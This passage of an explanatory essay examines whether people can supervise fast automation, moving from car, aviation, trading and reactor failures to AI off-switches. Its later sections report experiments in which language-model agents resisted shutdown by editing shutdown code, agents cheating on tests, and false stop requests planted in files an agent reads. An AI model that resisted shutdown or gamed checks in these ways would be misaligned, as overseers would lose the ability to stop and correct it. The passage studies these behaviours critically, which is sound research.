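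The length of each glance away from the road matters more than the total time spent looking away. Suppose a driver has those 1.9 seconds and needs one of them to recognise a pedestrian and press the brake, which leaves 0.9 seconds to spare. If the driver looks down for five seconds and a pedestrian comes into view during the first 4.1, the driver will look up too late to brake in time. Ten separate half-second glances also add up to five seconds, but each is short enough to leave time to brake.

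NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. The half-hour limit on attention can't fully excuse her, because she had put the phone in place before the drive began. But NTSB also described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop checking a machine that seldom fails. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The research that NTSB cites found that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so each uneventful trip makes operators slightly less likely to catch the next failure.

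Uber had also removed most of the safeguards that might have compensated for a distracted operator. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two people to one. Supervisors rarely looked at the recordings from the interior cameras, which would have revealed the phone. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggest that the system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

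The driving system had the information that the operator lacked. It tracked the woman for more than four seconds before it identified an emergency, partly because it discarded the record of her movements each time it reclassified her. It then waited a second without sounding an alert, because Uber was worried about false alarms and expected the operator to deal with real emergencies. The alert came too late for anyone to act on it.

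### Understanding: the Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots are much better placed than Uber's operator was. They train for years, work in pairs, and often have minutes to solve a problem at altitude. Two Boeing 737 MAX crews noticed immediately that something was wrong and tried to correct it with their controls, but both planes crashed.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and these tended to push its nose up when the wings already met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down in that situation. The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

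On 29 October 2018, one of the sensors on Lion Air flight 610 wrongly read about 20 degrees higher than the other. Over about six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew countered each push, but only partly countered the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a similar fault brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing all 157 on board.

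In September 2019, NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* examined how Boeing had analysed the risk. Boeing had assumed that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser (the tail surface that MCAS moved), correct it at once and follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser just as MCAS would. But it did not simulate the broken sensor that might cause the movement, so the test left out the failure's other effects.

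In the real flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, while other alerts indicated that the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. Each alert suggests a different problem with its own checklist. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how this combination would affect pilots. Extra alarms help operators notice a problem sooner, but they can also make it slower to decide what to do. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that too many flashing red lights would confuse operators. The NTSB drew a parallel with Air France flight 447, whose crew in 2009 could not connect a series of failure messages with the blocked speed probes that had caused them.

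Federal guidelines assumed that a pilot would respond to this kind of failure within four seconds. The House Transportation Committee (2020) found that in 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had called the result "catastrophic". CBS News reports that six internal documents mentioned the outcome over several years. Boeing did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. The company has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response times were wrong.

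The assumption also affected how Boeing built the aircraft. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, the expected response of four seconds or less was one reason Boeing classified an MCAS failure as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Less severe categories have less demanding safety requirements, so relying on pilots to make up for a faulty MCAS allowed Boeing to build one that depended on a single sensor. Boeing later gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser without repeating the safety assessments.

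The Lion Air crew reacted to MCAS repeatedly for minutes, so slow reactions alone can't explain the crash. They apparently never worked out what was moving the nose. Most pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches that disconnect the stabiliser's motor and apparently used them, as the procedure required, but the nose was already so far down that they had to keep pulling hard to stay level. The flight data suggest that the motor was reconnected about half a minute before the crash. MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

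The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same sensor fault. Their captain noticed the nose-down movements, switched off the motor, switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off for good. The crew then adjusted the stabiliser by hand and flew on to their destination. This gives some reason to trust pilots, since trained people can evidently diagnose a fault that nobody has described to them. But one success in three flights is far below the near-certainty that Boeing's analysis required.

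### Acting: Knight Capital

Sometimes people notice a problem but have no realistic chance of acting in time. Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software began buying and selling shares that nobody had ordered, and in 45 minutes it acquired positions that eventually cost the company more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains the error.

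Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed one, so it still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once activated that program. When customers' orders arrived with the setting on, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth ran the old program.

The old program split each large order into small ones and was supposed to stop when they had filled the large one. But in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted the shares and had not retested the program, so the eighth server never received the signal to stop. It generated millions of small orders from 212 customer orders, which led to four million trades.

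Knight's staff had a chance to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30. Starting at about eight that morning, an internal system sent 97 e-mails that named the old program. But Knight had not designed these e-mails as alarms, and staff did not usually read them.

Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. Knight had given the account a limit of $2 million but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The monitoring program did not display the limit or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both the shares it had bought and those it had sold without owning them. At an even rate, these positions would have grown by nearly $2.5 million a second and passed the limit in less than a second.

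Knight's engineers tried to find the cause while the system went on trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, but those servers then began running the old program too, which made the problem worse. With several minutes and a test system, the engineers would probably have seen the mistake. Instead, they were guessing under pressure, because each minute of the incident cost the company about $10 million on average.

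Knight's deployment error was an ordinary one, and the SEC said that a simple check by a second person could have caught it. This supports human supervision before a system starts running. A colleague who compared the eight servers the evening before would have had hours to notice that one was different. During the incident, only an automatic limit could have acted quickly enough. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under a rule that requires brokers to have such limits.

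### One person and many machines

Automation saves little labour if every machine needs its own supervisor. Companies therefore want one person to look after many machines, helping each only when it has a problem. How many people they need depends on a short formula:

operators busy = number of machines × requests per machine per second × seconds per request

Suppose a company runs 1,000 driverless cars, and an operator spends 30 seconds on each request for help. If each car makes one request every two hours (7,200 seconds), the requests keep 1,000 × 30/7,200 ≈ 4.2 operators busy on average. The company needs a few more than that because requests sometimes arrive together. If requests arrive at random, standard queueing theory predicts that with ten operators only about 1% of them will have to wait.

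Suppose something unusual happens across the city and each car needs help every five minutes. At 30 seconds per request, the same formula gives 1,000 × 30/300 = 100 operators. The ten on duty can answer 20 requests a minute, but the cars initially make 200. Cars that are waiting make no further requests, so the queue stops growing once only about 100 cars are still moving. By then, nearly 900 are stopped in the road, and each waits about 45 minutes for help.

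Waymo had a milder version of this problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights in much of San Francisco. According to Waymo, its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But so many requests came at once that the answers were delayed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

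The condition on timing was partly met, because a car that stops and waits gives its supervisor more time. This design suits a taxi on a city street, where a delay is usually just a nuisance, although it is more serious when a fire engine is stuck behind the car. The design wouldn't work for an aircraft, which can't stop and wait. The requests for help also weren't independent of one another, and neither were the Waymo errors at the construction zone on Route 101. A company that staffs for an average day will have too few supervisors on a day when most of its machines need one.

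Waymo said that it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution in its early days and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. It planned to give the cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. The main fix, then, was to make the cars rely less on people. That may well make the service safer, but it does little to show that human supervision can grow with the number of machines.

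### Reviewing the work of AI agents

Developers usually supervise AI agents that write software through code review. Before a change goes into the main program, a developer reads it and either approves it or sends it back. He et al. examined this practice in a July 2026 study of 802 developers. Code review is older than AI, and it worked partly because the author and the reviewer were both human, so they wrote and read at comparable speeds.

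Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer can carefully read 400 lines of code an hour and supervises five agents that each write 1,000 lines an hour. Every hour of the agents' work then needs 12.5 hours of reading. The developer is in the same position as the ten operators with 1,000 cars, except that a driverless car stays where it is until somebody answers. The developer can clear the queue at any time by approving changes without reading them properly, which looks much like very efficient supervision to an outsider.

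A more honest response is to read a sample. The developer in this example has time for 8% of the code. If the agents make the same kind of mistake in ten separate changes, and the developer reads each change with a probability of 8%, the chance of seeing at least one of them is

1 − 0.92^10 ≈ 57%

Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to discover an agent's habits, but it won't reliably stop a single harmful change, since 92% of harmful changes will go through unread. Automated tests can cover all the code, but agents sometimes cheat on them, as o3 did.

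Code review has a great advantage over the cockpit and the trading floor because new code can't harm customers until somebody releases it. The company could fully meet the timing condition by holding every change until a person has understood it, but in the example above it would then get only 8% of the speed it was paying for. Whether supervision works here depends less on how fast people react than on how much delay the company will accept.

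This advantage disappears when an agent acts directly on live systems, for example by changing settings on a running server or sending messages to customers. Even then, people may have time to intervene. OpenAI's staff received an alarm two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in but, like the Lion Air crew, did not understand what they were seeing.

### Whether alerts, training and monitors can close the gap

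People who are confident about supervision can reply that all these failures had remedies, many of which the organisations involved adopted. Uber put a second person back in its test cars, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed a camera that tracks the operator's gaze. If the operator looks away for several seconds, the system sounds an alert and sends a report to a supervisor. The NTSB judged that the second person and the camera begin to address the weaknesses that contributed to the crash.

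Aviation offers the better test, because thousands of crews have flown the MAX since Boeing changed it. Boeing had resisted expensive simulator training for MAX pilots but agreed to support it in January 2020, according to Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*. By September the FAA had tentatively approved several design changes (Fortune, 2020), and in November it let the aircraft fly again. MCAS now compares the two sensors and stays off if they disagree substantially. It pushes the nose down only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and never further than pilots can counter by pulling on the column.

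Two Boeing 737 MAXs crashed fatally within five months, when fewer than 400 were in service, and the FAA then grounded the plane. In the four years after it returned to service, none crashed fatally, although the fleet grew to well over 1,000. A panel blew out of one in flight in January 2024 because of a manufacturing fault, but nobody died.

We can't tell from this record how much better pilots have become at supervising MCAS, because the new training and the new software arrived together, and the software now prevents most of the emergencies that the training prepares pilots for. The other cases have the same problem, because in each one the organisation involved, or its regulator, proposed both fixes that help the supervisor and fixes that make the supervisor less necessary.

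| Case | Repairs that help the supervisor | Repairs that work without one |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Second operator, camera that tracks gaze | Car brakes in emergencies, and Volvo's own system stays on |
| 737 MAX | Simulator training, clearer alerts | MCAS compares two sensors and pushes once |
| Knight Capital | Plan for when to disconnect a faulty system | Limits that block orders automatically |
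| San Francisco power cut | Better emergency plans | Cars rely less on confirmation from people |

The repairs in the last column matter most when there are only seconds to respond. Bainbridge recommended the same division in 1983. If a failure develops over several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut the process down. If it develops within seconds and without warning, the response has to be automatic. If engineers can't make that response reliable, they should not build the plant unless they can accept the consequences of failure. She thought that people working without time pressure could be "impressive problem solvers". Practice on a simulator can extend what they do under pressure, but it can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated. She added that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to intervene, may require the most spending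 on operator training.

People can supervise fast machines if automatic safeguards handle the first seconds of a problem and leave the machine in a state where it can safely wait for a person. Such safeguards are easy to build when a simple program can measure the danger, for example by checking whether two sensors give different readings or an account has exceeded its limit.

For AI agents, the automatic safeguard is often another model that reads the agent's reasoning and actions. Boredom does not affect these monitors as it does human supervisors. OpenAI calculated that its current monitors would have given more than a day's warning of the Hugging Face break-in, which is a strong point in their favour. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts also helps, because the agent no longer keeps running while a supervisor is undecided.

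A monitor that reads a model's reasoning may work less well on the next model, whereas a comparison between two sensors will work as well on the next aircraft as it does on the 737 MAX. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor. If reasoning keeps getting harder to monitor, developers will have to rely more on slowing agents down or holding back their work until somebody has checked it.

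## The off switch

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing suggested that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". The fifth premise in the case for confidence is that people can always turn a machine off and that it then stays off. A reliable off switch would make up for many other weaknesses, because a supervisor who can't work out what a machine is doing could still stop it.

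An off switch protects people only if stopping makes the machine safe, the command to stop reaches it, and the machine does nothing to prevent the stop. Reactors and cars have done harm after an emergency stop, and a military drone once kept flying because no command could reach it. More recently, researchers have seen AI agents work against their own off switches in experiments.

### How a machine stops

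IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways of stopping a machine (Schneider Electric, *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?*). A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately, so the machine coasts or drops to rest. A category 1 stop uses the motors to bring the machine to rest, then cuts their power. A category 2 stop also uses the motors to stop the machine, but leaves their power on afterwards. A heavy grinding wheel may spin for a minute after a category 0 stop, while a category 1 stop can use the motor as a brake and halt the wheel in seconds.

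An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, so the motors always end up without power. The standard also requires an emergency stop to override all other functions in every mode of operation, according to a manual from the motor maker JVL. ISO 13850, the standard specifically for emergency stops, requires the stop to hold until somebody resets it by hand where it was triggered, according to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*. Resetting the button allows a restart but must not cause one.

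Factory robots suit these rules well. ABB's *Product manual* for its IRC5 robot controller describes safety inputs that trigger a category 0 or 1 stop. In a typical arm, electricity holds the brakes open against springs, so the arm locks in place when the power fails. Switching it off puts it in a safe state, meaning that people can leave it without it causing harm. Engineers who have worked with such arms have good reason to trust the switch.

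### Robots that fall over

A walking robot has no safe state in the middle of a step. Its weight is often not above the foot it is standing on, so its motors have to keep correcting its balance. If somebody cuts the power, it falls. Brakes that lock the joints would not help much, because a rigid body still falls if it is off balance. "It can fall over and crush you," Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore said in an article carried by Mint.

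The energy of a fall is the robot's mass times the strength of gravity times the distance its centre of mass drops. For an 80-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, that is

80 × 9.81 × 0.8 ≈ 630 joules

This is as much as a 10-kilogram weight releases when it falls from 6.4 metres, roughly the height of a two-storey house. A copy of the robot at half the scale would have an eighth of the mass and fall half as far:

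10 × 9.81 × 0.4 ≈ 39 joules

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Rodney Brooks argues that people who feel safe beside the small humanoids at trade fairs may badly misjudge the large ones. He advises staying at least 3 metres from a full-size robot that is walking. Doubling a robot's length, width and height makes it eight times as heavy, Brooks notes. The larger robot also falls twice as far, so its fall releases 16 times as much energy. Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots, which gives him a commercial interest in the argument, but the physics doesn't depend on it.

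When a humanoid robot stumbles, its motors put a lot of energy into the legs to regain balance. If it falls anyway, the fast-moving legs add to the danger of the fall. A reader suggested to Brooks that the robot could cut its motors as soon as it detected a fall. Brooks answered that the energy would still be there, "like an axe falling on you".

A category 1 stop would let the robot kneel or sit down before losing power, but it takes time and relies on the same sensors, joints and software that may have caused the emergency. Neura Robotics, a German company, told the same reporter that its 80-kilogram humanoid first tries to recover its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapses straight down. The collapse releases as much energy as a sideways fall, but the robot lands where it was standing instead of on somebody a metre and a half away. Another maker, Dexmate, puts its robots on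 wheels with the battery in the base, so they stay upright without power. An expert panel at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is working on a stability standard, which it expects to publish by mid-2028. Until then, builders have to decide for themselves what an emergency stop on a walking robot should do.

### When stopping is not enough

A nuclear reactor's emergency stop drives neutron-absorbing rods into the core to end the chain reaction. An operator at Chernobyl pressed the button at 1:23:40 a.m. on 26 April 1986. Each rod had a length of graphite below its absorbing section, and full insertion took about 18 seconds. As the rods started down from their highest position, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction there sped up before the absorbing sections arrived.

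Three seconds after the operator at Chernobyl pressed the button, the reactor's power had risen from about 200 megawatts to more than 530. Fuel channels then burst, and the rising pressure lifted the reactor's 1,000-tonne support plate, which jammed the rods halfway down, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events*. Whether the rods started the runaway is still debated, as Nuclear Engineering International notes. Another explanation is that the pumps were slowing down and the water at the bottom of the core had begun to boil. If so, the button didn't cause the disaster, but it worked too slowly to prevent it and probably made it worse. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), which revised an earlier international account, listed the rods' design and slow insertion among the main faults. Engineers had measured the effect of the graphite in the rods at a reactor in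 Lithuania in 1983, so some people knew about the flaw, but the operators who relied on the switch did not.

At Fukushima, on 11 March 2011, the switch worked. Sensors detected the earthquake, and the rods went into all three running reactors and ended the chain reaction. But the radioactive material that a reactor produces keeps giving off heat as it decays. Engineers estimate this heat, as a share of the reactor's earlier power, with the formula

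0.066 × (t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2))

where T is the number of seconds the reactor ran and t is the number since it stopped. After a year of operation, the formula gives 6.4% one second after shutdown, 1.1% after an hour and 0.5% after a day. The two larger reactors at Fukushima had each produced about 2,400 megawatts of heat, so a day later each still gave off about 11 megawatts, enough to boil away four litres of water every second. The tsunami had flooded the generators that powered the cooling pumps. All three cores melted, although every reactor had been off since before the wave arrived.

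Software can also stop a machine in the wrong way. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, which was owned by General Motors. The taxi braked hard, hit her and came to a halt. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact. It responded to side impacts by pulling over, so the car drove on about 6 metres with the woman underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

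Pulling over is a sensible response to most crashes, since a car that blocks a lane may cause another crash. The designers chose a reasonable safe state but relied on the car to detect what had just happened. A safety monitor has the same problem, because it also needs a safe state to switch to. So does an AI agent that works on computer files. If somebody stops it after it has deleted a company's old customer records and before it has written the new ones, the company is left with neither. Databases avoid this with transactions, groups of steps that take effect together or not at all. Engineers could require the same of an agent's riskier actions, but not of those that nobody can undo, such as sending an e-mail.

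### Getting the command through

Pressing the emergency stop on a factory robot usually breaks an electrical circuit, as opening the gate of a robot cell does. A loose plug or a cut cable also breaks the circuit, so the machine stops if the switch itself fails. A mobile robot can't trail a wire, but it can be built to run only while it receives a steady signal from a transmitter.

It is hard to choose how long the robot should wait for a missing signal before it stops. Suppose the transmitter sends ten signals a second and 1% of them are lost at random. A robot that stops after one missing signal will stop needlessly about every ten seconds. If it waits for three missing signals in a row, a false stop happens about once in 28 hours, and if it waits for five, about once in 32 years. But waiting for five means the robot keeps moving for half a second after a real failure. Radio signals tend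 to fail in bursts, for example when the robot goes behind a steel door, so real robots would stop needlessly more often than this.

An aircraft can't simply stop when it loses its signal, so military drones normally follow a programmed route to give the link time to return. On 13 September 2009, an American MQ-9 Reaper stopped responding over Afghanistan and flew on towards the border with Tajikistan. The US Air Force sent a fighter, which hit the drone's engine with a missile. The operators then regained contact and steered the drone into a mountainside. People kept control only because they had a faster aircraft nearby and were willing to destroy the drone.

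Switching off an AI agent means stopping every copy of it. The developer can easily stop copies on its own servers if it knows which programs to stop, but it has no command to stop copies elsewhere. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it up), anybody can download and run the model, and only whoever runs a copy can switch it off.

### The off-switch game

None of the machines so far had any reason to stay on. People who expect AI agents to be different usually argue that an agent has to keep running to finish nearly any task, not that it would fear death. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues modelled this argument mathematically to find out when a robot would leave its off switch alone.

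The game involves a robot of the kind Russell recommends, which serves a person but is unsure what they want. The robot is considering an action. It can act at once and prevent the person from interfering, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. Switching off is worth 0 to the person, whether the person or the robot does it.

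Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is

10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1)

Suppose also that the person makes the wrong decision with probability e. If the robot waits, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so the expected value is

10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e)

Waiting beats acting when p − e is greater than 2p − 1, which simplifies to

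e < 1 − p

The robot therefore leaves the decision to the person only if the person errs less often than the robot thinks it would by going ahead. The person's error rate must also be lower than the probability that the action is good (e < p), or the robot would do better to switch itself off. If the robot is 90% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 8. Waiting is worth 8.5 if the person errs 5% of the time, but only 7 if the person errs 20% of the time.

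If the person never makes mistakes, waiting for the person's decision is never worse for the robot than acting, however sure the robot is, because the person stops only bad actions, which the robot also aims to avoid. But a robot that is certain will always bypass the switch if the person sometimes makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for a version in which the person first tells the robot something about their preferences.

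A machine can be right to bypass its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. But people want an off switch mainly for cases in which the machine is wrong and hasn't detected its error. Suppose a good action is worth 10 and a bad one −10. A robot puts the chance that its action is good at 99% when it is really 50%, and the person who can switch it off errs 5% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and waiting for the person's decision is worth 9.4, so it acts. At the real odds, acting is worth 0 and waiting 4.5. The off-switch game makes a robot safe only if the robot's confidence is justified, and engineers would need the switch less if they could be sure of that.

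People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and the model allows for this. The chance that the person allows an action worth U becomes

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where the e is now the mathematical constant, and a larger β means a less reliable person. If β is 5, the person errs 45% of the time when 1 unit is at stake, 12% of the time with 10 units, and 0.2% of the time with 30. If the robot's uncertainty about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best choice is

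Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here E[π′(U)] measures how strongly, on average, the person's decisions follow the value of the action, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because interruptions are not random. It grows with the robot's uncertainty and disappears if the person presses the switch at random. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if interruptions were random.

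A robot with no idea what people want is useless, so designers can't simply make it as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but less valuable, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. The model also assumes that the robot can learn about the action's value only from the person's decision. A robot with another source of information might disable the switch, use that source, and then decide for itself.

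### Experiments on shutdown

Developers have not built today's AI agents on this model. They train agents to complete tasks and follow instructions, which leaves open what an agent does when the two conflict. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) tested such conflicts in more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Their organisation, Palisade Research, studies whether people can control AI agents.

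Each model had to solve simple maths problems on a computer, fetching them one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that fetching the next problem would shut the computer down. The model could let this happen and leave the task unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown program and carry on. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that three of the most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when nobody had told them to allow it.

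When the user's message told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when a clearer version said to allow the shutdown even if it interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instruction took priority over all others.

The study's summary gives a higher figure, up to 97% resistance despite an explicit instruction. The 72% is for trials with the instruction in the user's message. Schlatter and colleagues also put the instruction in the system prompt, the standing text a developer uses to set up a model, and models consistently obeyed it less there. The 97% probably comes from those trials. If so, the instruction had no effect on at least one model when it was placed where a company would normally put its safety rules.

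In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* (2026), Palisade Research then repeated the idea with a robot dog. A language model controlled the dog and had to patrol a room. It could see through the dog's camera, and the room contained a red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN". When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, for example by changing the relevant code. It did so in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Ten trials are too few to show that the physical robot resisted less, since 3 in 10 is compatible with any true rate from about 7% to 65%. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown made resistance rarer in simulation but did not end it.

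The dog's button did not meet the machinery standards for an emergency stop, which must override everything the controller does. The button worked through code that the model could edit. Engineers could have put a relay between the battery and the motors instead. The experiment still shows the risk of building a robot's off switch in software and then giving a model access to that software.

### Self-preservation or unclear instructions

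Google DeepMind's researchers suspected that the models were confused about which instruction mattered more. Their paper *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) describes a similar test with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers counted anything but immediate compliance as a failure, even a harmless look at the files, so their rates are not comparable with Palisade's.

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied at once |
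|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and you must allow it | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before every other instruction, and here is how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you | 100% |
| Shut down after you have finished the task | 100% |

Each figure comes from about 1,000 trials. With the clarified instructions, o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, also stopped resisting. A participant in a one-week project published by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, repeated part of the experiment using Palisade's code. In that test, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 trials with an instruction in the system prompt, and in none of 100 with DeepMind's wording. By the rule of three, 100 trials without resistance show only that the rate is below 3%, and DeepMind's 1,000 trials show only that it is below 0.3%.

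The threat of replacement should have brought out any strong drive to survive, but it did not. In 89% of the cases where Gemini received the simpler warning and failed to comply, it wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. Google DeepMind concluded that the test reveals a risk of accidents more than a model with its own agenda, though the researchers did not rule out a mild preference for staying on. They also warned that resistance might return in a changed environment.

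One reader objected under DeepMind's post that the models had followed the reasoning that worries people, in which staying on is useful for the task, and that clear instructions had merely outweighed it. The reader argued that developers can forbid such shortcuts one at a time but can't list them all in advance. A second commenter defended the study, replying that the results show only an agent trying to finish a particular job, not a general tendency to preserve itself.

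For an operator, an agent's motive matters less than whether the off switch works. A model that disables a shutdown to finish its math problems is as hard to stop as one that does so to preserve itself. But the motive affects the remedy. If the cause is unclear instructions, engineers can easily fix them wherever they foresee a conflict between the task and the shutdown. DeepMind's results are good evidence for this, but they leave open how to handle conflicts that engineers don't foresee.

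### Whether agents would resist in a catastrophe

Anyone who warns of an AI catastrophe has to explain why nobody would switch the system off in time. The usual answer is that it is hard to design a capable agent that reliably lets people switch it off. Thorstad examines four arguments for this answer and asks whether each covers the situations that matter most, in which the agent's actions would lead to human extinction or something comparably permanent.

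The oldest of the four has three steps:

1. For many goals, an agent is more likely to succeed if it keeps running.
2. Agents with many different goals will therefore probably try to keep running.
3. They will therefore probably avoid being shut down.

Thorstad objects that the second step doesn't follow if an agent has several goals. Staying on may help with one and conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. Thorstad also argues that the conclusion is too weak, because it isn't about catastrophes in particular. An agent that wants a company to prosper has no reason to want a catastrophe that kills the customers. This is a good objection, but it applies only if the agent foresees the catastrophe. An agent that doesn't will weigh the shutdown against its task as usual.

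The next argument appeals to the experiments. Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown and that some future ones probably will unless developers intervene, but he denies that this tells us much about catastrophes. He argues that letting the maths problems continue would have harmed nobody, that the main evidence is one study of one task, that one of the 13 models accounted for most of the resistance after clear instructions, and that DeepMind removed the resistance with better wording. The point about wording is the strongest. The point about a single model is weaker, because people need the switch to work on every widely used model, and that model, Grok 4, was widely used. The harmlessness of the task is also a reason for concern, since the models resisted shutdown when only some sums were at stake.

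The third argument is a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. It concerns an agent that can prevent people from pressing a shutdown button, leave the button alone, or press it. If the agent meets six conditions and prefers what will happen if the button stays unpressed, it will prevent people from pressing it. Most of the conditions are standard assumptions about consistent preferences. The contentious one is that the agent cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it has tampered with the button.

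Thorstad answers with a story about his dog, which drops something disgusting from its mouth when he asks. The dog would rather eat it, but not once he has asked. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop. As in the off-switch game, the request is evidence that something is wrong. An agent that cares about people's wishes won't be indifferent to tampering after that. Thornley argues that it would be hard to train an agent that always does what people want. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well short of that and still stop when somebody urgently warns it of a disaster.

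The last argument comes from Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár. They assume that training determines an agent's goals only in the situations it has met, and that in a new situation, every set of goals consistent with the training is equally likely. Shutting down is then one option among many, so most of the possible agents avoid it. Thorstad thinks this assumption is plainly wrong about modern models. A person who has learned not to steal doesn't need a separate lesson for each new object, and models also generalize to new cases, though imperfectly.

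Thorstad's replies to the two theorems depend on the agent taking the request seriously. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 gives some reason to doubt that it will. Gemini's reasoning often treated the shutdown message as a possible trick, and Mythos 5 explained away signs that its target was real. An agent that mistakes an urgent warning for part of a test learns nothing from it. Thorstad has shown that the arguments for catastrophe need more support, but engineers who want to rely on the switch still need evidence that it will work.

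He also warns that solving the wrong problem can have serious drawbacks. Thornley and others have trained simple agents to have no preference about how long they run. In their tests, an agent collects coins on a grid and can press a button to lengthen the game. Suppose a short game yields 1 coin and a long one 10. An ordinary agent always takes the long game and gets 10, while the indifferent agent chooses at random and averages 5.5. This loss occurs when only the agent can extend its run. Usually, though, the people in charge can leave a useful agent running, so they lose much less from its indifference.

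### Newer models

In October 2026, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, published better evidence in *ShutdownMod*. They inserted requests to stop into recordings of agents working on programming tasks and noted what the model did next. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models, using six kinds of request that ranged from a plain "stop now" to a warning that the budget had nearly run out. Some of the recordings came from real developers' conversations.

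In the main tests, each agent could check a digital signature to confirm that a request to stop came from its operator. The models failed to stop 0.8% of the time on one set of tasks, 1.4% on the real conversations and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. In a smaller set of tests, the agents had no way to check. The researchers also hid false requests in files that the agents read while working, to test whether the agents would ignore them and carry on.

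| Model, on Terminal-Bench 2 | Didn't stop, with signature check | Didn't stop, without it | Stopped by a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
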